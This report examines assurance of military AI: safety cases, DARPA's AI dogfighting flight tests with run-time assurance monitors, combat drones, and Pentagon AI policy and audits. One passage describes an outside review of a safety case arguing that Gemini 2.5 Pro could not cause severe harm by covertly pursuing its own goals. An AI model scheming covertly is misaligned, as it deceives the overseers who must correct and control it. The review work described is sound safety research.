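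According to Leveson's slides, the inquiry blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. This goes further than Haddon-Cave's own account, which lists the safety case as one of seven factors, along with poor design and funding cuts. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Wilkinson, a risk consultant who reviewed a paper by Leveson, replies that mature regimes such as Britain's had already adopted most of the paper's recommendations. But the Nimrod's safety case was also British, so mature regimes can still produce bad safety cases.

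Reviewers may not correct the bias, because they often disagree with one another. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed how two safety experts had scored about 170 AI-written objections to assurance cases for a car's cruise control and for CERN's particle collider. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When judging the reasons behind the cruise-control objections, they agreed on 42 of 75, or 56%, slightly less than the 57% expected by chance.

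The study gives only a rough idea of how reviewers would judge a whole case. Two experts rated individual objections, and both gave most of them the top mark, so they would often have agreed by chance. However, people who work on real cases describe the same problem. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, and nine were concerned that different assessors reach different results.

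### Three replies

One response is to bring in reviewers with no stake in the outcome. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people spent about four person-months examining a published safety case for a civilian AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, partly because this would require the stealth of a top human expert. The reviewers objected that severe harm does not require stealth, citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers. They also could not tell exactly which system the case covered, or whether the company had used the case in deciding to release the model.

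This review was possible because DeepMind had published its case. A defence ministry could not publish its detector's weaknesses, so it would need outside reviewers with security clearance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) tried outside assurance on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and found problems specific to each. It recommends involving outsiders throughout development, because problems are usually cheaper to fix early.

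Teams can also argue against their own case. One of Diemert's interviewees had worked on safety cases for every release of a product before the team first tried this. The team found about 25 new problems, roughly a dozen of which were hard to fix. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous cases, requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which responds to both Leveson and Haddon-Cave, says that a good case also examines why a system may be unsafe. If so, Leveson's method and assurance cases are compatible, since searching for dangers is a good way to find defeaters.

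Searching for counter-arguments has its own weaknesses. Diemert's interviewees had no clear rule for when to stop, and a team can make its case look stronger by raising weak objections and answering them. Kapusta and colleagues do not include a search for counter-arguments in their list of steps. Their assessments are for finding problems in the system, but the problem with the ambulance pictures was in the reasoning. A reviewer might still spot it, but the framework would be stronger if it required a search for counter-arguments.

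Agreed criteria could reduce disagreement among reviewers. *LLMs as Judges* describes the review criteria in the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing assurance cases as diagrams. Reviewers trace each claim to its evidence, look for circular arguments, check that the case is complete and unambiguous, and try to defeat it. These criteria do not define how much evidence is enough. Adler and Klaes criticize an earlier framework on similar grounds, because it explained how to assess a case but not when to accept it. Their criticism applies equally to the Pentagon proposal.

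Criteria for particular kinds of evidence would be more useful here than a single score for the whole argument, which would not solve this problem. For the ambulance claim, reviewers could require 300 separate encounters, separate results for vehicles with hidden markings, and a list of every version the contractor tested. NASA (2016) found that methods that calculate confidence in an argument from numbers assigned to its parts can give implausible results. Only two of Diemert's 19 interviewees had used such a method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of these methods.

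### Evidence that the framework works

Kapusta and colleagues do not report any programme that has used the framework. They acknowledge that putting it into practice requires more detail about the steps and how they fit existing policies, and leave templates, guides and examples to future work. They expect clear requirements and less duplicated testing to get systems into service faster, but provide no measurements. Thirteen of Diemert's interviewees named extra work as an obstacle to assessing cases properly, so any time saved on duplicate reports could be spent on the review.

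There is little evidence about the wider method either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, although their university, York, did much of the early research on them. They note that most other safety activities are also hard to evaluate, so the useful comparison is between safety cases and the alternatives. The Pentagon could make a small comparison of this kind before adopting the framework widely. It could give two groups of reviewers the same test reports on a detector with known faults, give only one group an assurance case as well, and count how many of those faults each group finds.

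## Flight tests of a machine-learned fighter pilot

Kapusta and colleagues could not report a programme that had used their framework, but by 2025 the Pentagon had several years of flight evidence on one kind of machine-learned system. In 2019 its research agency, DARPA, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to develop software that could dogfight, or fight other aircraft at close range, and that pilots would trust. The test aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other types of aircraft. The software, called an agent, flew the jet over California with safety pilots in the cockpit, ready to take over.

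The main claim was about safety rather than winning. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall says the team showed that machine-learned software could safely fly dynamic combat manoeuvres. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, says people who see only a dogfighting machine miss the point, because the lessons would apply to any task an autonomous system might do.

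### From the simulator to a real fighter

The agents learned in simulation by trying manoeuvres and adjusting their behaviour to earn more reward. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they went through "billions" of simulated runs. In August 2020, the winner of a DARPA contest between agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated matches. But nobody had yet trained that agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). The early simulations left out the aircraft's structural limits, so an agent could have won with a turn that would break a real F-16. Engineers added those limits before the agents flew.

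DARPA had planned to try the agents next on subscale aircraft but went straight to the full-size jet, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). As a result, the agents' first real aircraft was a fighter with people in it. Skipping the subscale phase was reasonable only because the X-62A had a safety system that did not depend on the agents.

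The first flights, 12 according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. The opponents and weapons were simulated. Four organisations supplied agents for ACE, and AFRL used the same flights to test its own agents for longer-range combat. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. DARPA did not describe these differences. The flights showed that an agent could control a real fighter, and that its simulator results did not precisely predict its behaviour in the air.

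In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Covering 2,000 feet at that speed takes about 1.1 seconds. Kendall has said that even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, so a safety pilot who first had to notice a mistake might have been too late.

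### What the campaign's numbers mean

Four figures summarise the campaign. The first three appear in an Air Force release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The fourth comes from a DARPA video quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

| Figure | What it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
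| 21 test flights | Agents flew a real fighter repeatedly | The number of engagements |
| Over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed | Engineers could correct faults quickly | Results for any single version |
| No use of the safety switch during the dogfights | Safety pilots saw no need to take over | How often automatic protections stepped in |
| No violations of the training rules | Agents kept to the safety and ethical norms of mock combat | Behaviour under the rules of a real war |

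The second figure makes the others harder to interpret. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that they loaded changes while the jet waited to take off, and that the crew switched between versions of an agent in the air. A series of different systems therefore produced the clean record. Even if one unchanged version had flown 21 independent flights without a violation, the earlier formula would put the upper bound on its chance of breaking a rule at 13% per flight. The record is better evidence about the test team, which changed software quickly without an accident, than about any agent.

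Such rapid changes also make decision traceability more important. The official accounts do not describe how the team recorded which version was flying at a given moment or what its training had included.

Officials refused to say who won, citing national security. Kendall had said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", and Fortune (2024) later reported that some versions were beating human pilots. Neither statement gives the number of fights or the starting positions, which can decide a dogfight. There is good reason to withhold such details, since an enemy could use them, but the public evidence is about safe flying and is little help in judging skill.

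The Test Pilot School provided some independent checking, because it flew agents that other organisations had written. However, the school and DARPA announced the results themselves, and both had an interest in the programme's success. No outside authority certified the agents. Colonel James Valpiani, who then led the school, said that neither civil nor military aviation had a way to certify machine-learned agents for flight-critical systems.

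### How run-time assurance works

Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots" in an interview with The Air Current, but said that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. The tests could be low risk because the X-62A's safety did not depend on the agents. A system that engineers had proved in the late 1990s monitored more than 200 limits and could disconnect an agent at any moment.

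Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial with an author at the Air Force, explain the general design:

1. An untrusted controller, which may be an agent or a person, proposes a command.
2. A monitor checks the aircraft's state and the command against fixed limits, such as a minimum altitude.
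3. If the aircraft will stay safe, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, a simpler backup that engineers have verified changes the command or takes over.

On the X-62A, the last step is a safety trip, in which the system disengages the agent, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Safety trips work without anyone pressing the safety switch, so the unused switch does not show that no trips occurred. The official accounts of the dogfights do not give the number of trips.

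A similar system has already saved ordinary F-16 pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The untrusted controller in this case was the unconscious student, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

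The difficult part is deciding when to step in. Hobbs and colleagues compare it to a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brake can save it. The monitor therefore has to ask whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits if it took over now. In symbols, if *H*(*t*) is the altitude that the aircraft would have *t* seconds after the backup took over, the safety margin is

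*m* = min *H*(*t*) − *H*<sub>floor</sub>

where the minimum covers the whole recovery. Suppose the floor is 5,000 feet and a diving jet needs 1,500 feet to level out. At 7,000 feet, the recovery would bottom out at 5,500, so the margin is 500 feet and the agent can keep control. At 6,500 feet the margin is zero and the backup must act. At 6,000 feet the jet is still above the floor, but it is too late to stay there.

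A sudden switch can disrupt a fight or startle a pilot, so some designs mix the two controllers gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the backup a share of control

λ = e^(−β*m*)

as long as the margin is positive, and full control when it reaches zero. The number β sets how early the backup makes itself felt. With β = 0.01 per foot, the backup has 0.7% of the control at a margin of 500 feet and 37% at 100 feet. A smaller β gives more warning but takes control away from the pilot sooner.

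### What it guarantees

With run-time assurance, engineers can prove that an aircraft will respect its limits whatever the agent does. They don't have to repeat the proof when they change the agent, so a team could rewrite 100,000 lines of code without a new safety argument for each change. Such a proof is probably the strongest kind of evidence available for a learned system, because no number of test flights could cover everything an agent might try.

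But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real aircraft differs much from the model. Singletary and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they tested their design on the X-62A in September 2024. In 14 test scenarios, human pilots tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, cross a boundary and pull too many g. The system kept the jet within the altitude limits and the boundary, but the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the jet's controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed.

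The overshoots were harmless, and an extra safety margin would have prevented them. The paper, whose lead author runs a company that develops such safety technology, counts all 14 scenarios as successes. People flew the tests, so the results do not show how the system would perform with an agent that had learned to fly close to the limits, though in principle the source of the commands makes no difference.

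### What it leaves open

A monitor can only enforce rules that engineers can express in terms of what the aircraft measures. The ACE team went beyond rules about altitude and g-force, training and testing agents to respect weapons engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire". Those rules depend mainly on positions. An aircraft's position and speed do not establish whether it is an enemy, since a friendly jet could be in the same place at the same speed.

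Run-time assurance would not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot missile could have flown within its limits and still hit a friendly aircraft. A monitor would have needed a source of identification other than IFF to catch the mistake. Pilots make such mistakes too. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the US Air Force lost an F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026, probably to another American fighter.

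The guarantee also does not cover tactical judgement. An agent could obey every limit while chasing a decoy and leaving the aircraft it was meant to protect. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to extend the method by checking whether a high-level command leaves a vehicle able to finish its journey. A car's checkpoints, forbidden areas and remaining budget are fairly easy to write down, but an air battle is much harder to specify because the commander's priorities may change within a minute.

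The backup may be dangerous in combat. Levelling the wings and climbing gently is a safe way to recover over a test range, but it would make the aircraft easy for an enemy to hit. A drone also has no safety pilot to take control after a safety trip, so it needs a backup that can continue the flight alone and, preferably, take threats into account.

### How the programme measured trust

ACE officials used the word "trust" in two ways. Valpiani defined it as whether an agent achieved its objectives while complying with the norms of safe flying, which is really trustworthiness. The programme also studied trust itself, by looking at how far pilots relied on an agent while they did other work. DARPA recorded pilots' physical responses using cockpit sensors in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa. In January 2023, it added a simulator test.

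In one live-flight experiment, funded by the Test Pilot School, nine pilots managed a wider mission while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. Across nine scenarios, researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, mental workload and performance on the mission task, and compared the results with the pilots' own ratings of trust. They found three possible signs of trust that they could measure during the flight: whether pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked across to check on it, and their mental workload. The researchers left it to later work to determine whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about right.

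*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which ACE partly funded, tested a system that helped pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. Pilots flew live combat manoeuvres with and without the system, while the agents only appeared to be in control. With the system, pilots performed better overall, reported more trust and had a lower workload.

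Better performance with less effort is useful, but more trust is good only if the agent is reliable enough to warrant it. The Patriot crews, for example, trusted their computer a great deal. A test of calibrated trust would need agents of different quality, or one agent that flew well in some conditions and badly in others. Researchers could run this test safely by pretending that an agent is in control while a human pilot acts out its mistakes.

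### Drones that fly with fighters

The Air Force wants to use what it learned from ACE in Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), drones that fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. It aims to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026).

The two designs furthest along are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. When the YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025, Anduril emphasised that it was semi-autonomous (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026. General Atomics' president blamed a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot in an Aviation Week interview (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

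The crash matters for run-time assurance because a backup can save an aircraft only if the equipment that carries out the backup's commands also works. The X-62A's experimental agent ran on top of a safety system that had been in use for more than 20 years, while a new drone may have new software at every level. The explanation for the crash also came from the manufacturer, which had a commercial interest in describing the fault as narrow.

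Two months later, the Air Force cleared its first CCAs for production and gave contracts to both companies, according to Scanlon (2026) in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. This was not necessarily reckless, since prototypes exist partly to reveal faults, but production began before the drones had practised much of their intended work. By September, the General Atomics drone was flying with crewed fighters, but real trials of teamwork were still to come, according to Trevithick (2026) in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*. In October, an F-22 pilot controlled Anduril's drone from the cockpit for the first time.

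The drones have since begun to use weapons. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) describes a test over the Mojave Desert in which one launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay. The target was digital, so the test showed that the missile could leave the aircraft properly, but not that the drone could choose a target. By December 2026, four CCAs were taking part in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

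The Air Force does not appear to have published its rules for approving and updating the drones' autonomy software, which are separate from the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The ACE experience suggests that the Air Force could keep the autopilot, monitor and backup under strict control and update the agents more often. Each new agent's tactics would still need testing, because the monitor does not check them, and the drone would need to record which version was flying. An update on the morning of a mission was acceptable with a safety pilot aboard but would be much harder to justify for an armed drone.

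### From the test range to combat

The evidence on aircraft handling should carry over fairly well to combat, because the physics of flight is the same there as in the California tests. However, battle damage or a different load of weapons would make the monitor's model less accurate. DARPA (2026) has extended this evidence beyond a single unusual aircraft by letting agents fly standard F-16s with an added kit.

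Tactical skill carries over less well because the agent's opponents in 2023 were American pilots who flew a familiar type of aircraft and followed the same training rules. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, points out that the X-62A tests lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions beyond air combat. An enemy could jam the sensors, or study an agent's habits and set a trap for it.

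Later tests have filled some of these gaps. In 2025, the Have Remy project trained agents to dodge missiles in randomly varied simulations, so that the real world would look like one more variation. At least five agents then flew on the X-62A against simulated missiles. The participants told Aerospace America that the skills carried over to real flight, though they were not judging the method by how many missiles the agents evaded. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Such a manoeuvre may surprise an enemy, but a human pilot flying alongside a drone needs to predict where it will go.

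In 2026, an agent used a live infrared sensor to find its target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a real aircraft in eight flights. These flights partly answer the complaint about sensors, but steering towards an aircraft is easier than deciding whether to attack it. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general at DARPA, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in real warfare.

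The existing flight evidence helps least with identification, but a test range could supply much more. Testers could freeze one version of an agent and send it into airspace with friendly, hostile and civilian aircraft, some jammed and some with failed IFF, as the Tornado probably had. Opposing pilots could fly against that version for weeks, with orders to find its weaknesses. The missiles could stay simulated, because testers need to know only which aircraft the agent would have fired at.

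## How the Pentagon governs AI and what auditors found

The X-62A's safety system could take over from an agent that flew badly. Software that labels imagery or drafts a battle plan has no comparable backup, so confidence in it depends more on rules about testing, records and approval. The Pentagon has issued such rules since 2020. In January 2026, its leaders ordered staff to remove those that slow the fielding of AI.

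### The 2020 principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent 15 months developing them, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*.

Under the "traceable" principle, staff must have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how people operate it. This includes "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation". An auditor could use that wording to ask which pictures trained the drone detector from the earlier examples. The wording doesn't clearly require a record of what the detector marked on a given day, so it supports requirements traceability better than decision traceability.

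The "governable" principle requires a means of spotting and preventing effects that nobody intended, and a way to "disengage or deactivate" a system in service that misbehaves. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* reports that the board had proposed "human or automated disengagement", but the department dropped those words. The final text therefore does not specify who or what must be able to stop a system. An off switch on the vehicle detector would help only if analysts noticed that the detector was missing vehicles.

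The "reliable" principle comes closest to the definition of assurance. It requires AI systems to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested and assured within those uses for as long as they are in service.

### From principles to 64 tasks

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set six priorities for putting the principles into practice: governance, warfighter trust, products and acquisition, validation of requirements, a responsible-AI "ecosystem", and the workforce. The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* of 2022 divided these priorities into 64 tasks, called lines of effort, and assigned the tasks to particular offices. CDAO, the AI office that helped write the claims-based framework, provides the guidance. The department's components (the armed services, commands and agencies) carry out the tasks and find the staff and money themselves.

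Each component's earliest tasks included appointing someone to lead its work on responsible AI. These leads had a year to send CDAO their best examples, failure modes and ways of reducing risk, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). Such reports could have helped one service learn about faults that another had already found.

GAO explains that the pathway was also meant to speed up adoption, on the premise that trust would overcome hesitancy. The Pentagon's leaders wanted speed in both 2022 and 2026, but the 2022 plan relied on evidence to achieve it.

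The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) found in its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* that the office (CDAO) was overdue with both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI adoption strategy. It also found that the missing policy caused confusion between CDAO and the chief information office. CDAO had already completed one of the evaluation's two recommendations by the time it was published. In August 2025 the department moved CDAO down a level, so that it reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

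### Which weapons need senior review

Directive 3000.09 sets the rules for autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 edition was in force when President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. That edition defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

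When a weapon needs senior review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against attacks that arrive very quickly or in large numbers.

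Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption when a battery is guarding a base against missiles, so senior officials would not have to review it. In Hawley's account, this mode launched the missile at Lieutenant White's jet.

The directive's testing rules also cover the exempt weapons. Engineers must verify and validate the hardware and software. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. After any change, regression tests must confirm that the weapon's safety features still work. The directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials, so a programme has to argue that it has tested enough.

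A stand-alone vehicle detector probably falls outside the directive, even if a regiment fires at whatever it marks. Definitions therefore matter, and they are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update and describes a gap in current policy, the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and requires a review of it every year. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents, and that American forces could lose access to foreign bases and airspace as a result. He also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. Rocco,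 in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the memorandum on behalf of an advocacy group, including its call for updated military AI policies.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). His strategy launched seven projects, including swarms of AI-enabled weapons, software agents for battle management, and GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to three million staff. Each project had six months to give its users a first demonstration, and its leader reports progress every month.

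Several of the strategy's orders affect assurance directly:

- CDAO must arrange for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. This is a primary criterion for buying models.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers" in several processes, among them test and evaluation, certification and the authorisation of software for military networks.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not set by statute.
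- CDAO must measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. Future funding depends mainly on the usage and mission measures.

Whether a team can properly test a model in 30 days depends on the task. To meet the earlier standard for an error rate below 1%, a team needs 299 independent checks without a serious error. If the model answers factual questions, a team that already has a set of questions with known answers could run that many checks in an afternoon. If the model helps plan operations and each check is a realistic headquarters exercise, the team would have to hold ten exercises a day to finish in 30 days.

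Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* overstates its objection that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance, since Hegseth also ordered measures of mission effect. Those measures could show that a planning tool halves the time needed to write a plan, but they would be much less likely to reveal that one plan in a thousand contains a disastrous mistake. Usage figures are even weaker evidence, because they show how much people rely on a tool but not whether that reliance is justified.

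### A new meaning for responsible AI

In 2020, "responsible" meant that personnel would use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they developed and used. The section on "clarifying" responsible AI in Hegseth's strategy is mainly about the models. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The department had 180 days to add standard terms allowing "any lawful use" to its contracts for AI services, a demand at the centre of its dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

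A lawful use of AI can still fall short of the department's 2020 principles. For example, a commander might lawfully ask a language model to estimate how many civilians are in a building, although nobody has tested whether it can. The "reliable" principle would require the department to define that use and test the model for it. The strategy neither repeals nor mentions the 2020 principles, but under it CDAO must bring existing AI guidance into line with the new instructions. GenAI.mil makes the "reliable" principle harder to meet, because three million people with a general-purpose model will find uses that nobody has defined.

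### The case for moving faster

Hegseth describes military AI as a race and argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the under secretary to whom CDAO now reports, similarly says in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth wants troops to have current models, try them in the field and report problems within days, so that developers can improve them faster than an enemy can adapt.

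NSPM-11 adds that earlier administrations' bureaucracy slowed adoption and made the forces dependent on single suppliers, while competitors fielded AI with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) argues that AI can protect troops and reduce harm to civilians by making operations more precise. If that is right, delay also leads to avoidable deaths, and a fair comparison must include the mistakes people make while waiting for a better tool.

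The June memorandum also calls for more assurance in some respects. It requires rigorous testing and gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI. It also calls for plans for an AI test range, subject to funding. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside a system's intended operating conditions, whereas the 2020 principle required testing only within defined uses.

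Under another provision, suppliers must not be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The administration wants to stop companies from withdrawing their products, but the rule could also help testers, because it would prevent a supplier from changing a model after its trial without telling anyone. The benefit will be small if the department itself replaces the model every few weeks without repeating the trial.

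### The audit of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, GAO published the audit of responsible AI at the Pentagon that a Senate committee had requested. CDAO officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. The officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

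The auditors surveyed ten components, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one use case each. Examples included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes gives these results:

| Topic | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
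| Monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it to be continuous; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified them; four had not |
| Match with the six responsible-AI priorities | Four said that none of the system's requirements matched |

The components had made more progress setting up committees than collecting evidence about their systems, and a committee can't judge whether a residual risk is acceptable if nobody has identified it.

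GAO warned that the results don't describe the whole department. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%. The components were describing their own work, so the actual situation may be worse. But they answered between June and August 2025, and some may have identified risks since then. The January 2026 strategy did not cause these gaps, because it came after the components answered.

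The auditors also found that the central Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Four components had problems during those months that they thought the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, were building their own governance structure and struggled to learn what others had done. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting out members' roles or how often they meet.

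CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (see also Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That is one person for every 126 reported use cases, compared with one for every 38 at full strength. The division doesn't have to review each case, since the components do most of the work, but the components depend on its guidance. Officials said the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its restructuring. In April 2026, almost four years after the department published the pathway, 29 of its 64 tasks were unfinished.

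Some of the gaps limit the evidence that components can collect. The Marine Corps reported that it could not use the responsible-AI tools on classified systems. The Air Force reported that it could not get enough information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. It needs contracts that give it access to that information, and more staff at CDAO would not solve the problem.

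GAO recommended that CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the division's need for staff. In an email, the department agreed to both recommendations. Ten days after GAO published its report, EconoTimes noted that both were still open and had no completion date.

The department has left similar advice unfinished before. In an earlier review, GAO recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce. The department partly agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but had provided no further information by September 2025. It has completed some recommendations from other reviews, and GAO confirmed that after one of them CDAO set up an annual check on whether its 2023 AI strategy needed updating.

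The auditors also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out their earlier recommendations. Both armed services committees had already included teams to manage, oversee and assess AI models in their versions of the defence authorisation act for 2026, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. LawAI recommends that Congress keep pressing the department's AI steering committee, and reports that Senator Jim Banks requested a briefing on the steering committee.

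### What reaches a programme office

Project managers must find all the rules that apply to a project before they can follow them. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, studied this problem in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. During the planning phase, a team writes its acquisition, test, cyber security and support strategies. It then builds and releases the software in short cycles during the execution phase.

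The researchers invented two programmes, one to buy an AI system and the other to buy conventional software. They divided each into episodes and followed it through the documents, decisions and reviews of the planning phase. At each point they judged whether the Pentagon's rules gave explicit, partial or no support for concerns that matter especially for AI, such as where training data came from or whether a model's performance declined.

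The rules worked well for general cyber security and for building software in modules. They provided weak guidance or none on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain and dealing with declining performance. Other documents filled some of these gaps, but the main instructions did not build that advice into the strategies teams have to write. Programme offices therefore had to interpret it themselves and could reach different answers.

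This is partly because the Pentagon issued its main instructions on buying and testing software in October and November 2020, before the 2022 pathway and CDAO's guidance on testing AI. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that a team may need, and only five are specifically about AI.

A team buying the vehicle detector could write a complete test strategy without stating how many missed vehicles should trigger retraining, or which tests the retrained version must pass. Reviewers who checked only for the required documents would find nothing missing. Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the existing process, and changes to the documents. Adding the questions to the test strategy would be an easy improvement, and might save time for teams that now have to search for the rules.

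The study covers the rules as they stood in November 2025, not real programmes. Managers might fill the gaps from experience or, if hurried, ignore even explicit guidance. But the department has few ways to spread good practice between offices. In a separate GAO review of how agencies buy AI, defence officials said they were not prepared to collect lessons learned because no policy required it. The auditors thought that, as a result, agencies were missing useful contract terms on data rights and testing.

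### Whether lighter oversight helps

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* reports that participants thought American companies could help the armed forces field advanced AI quickly and at scale. They also warned that technological leadership might not bring military advantage, and that AI could outpace the institutions meant to govern it.

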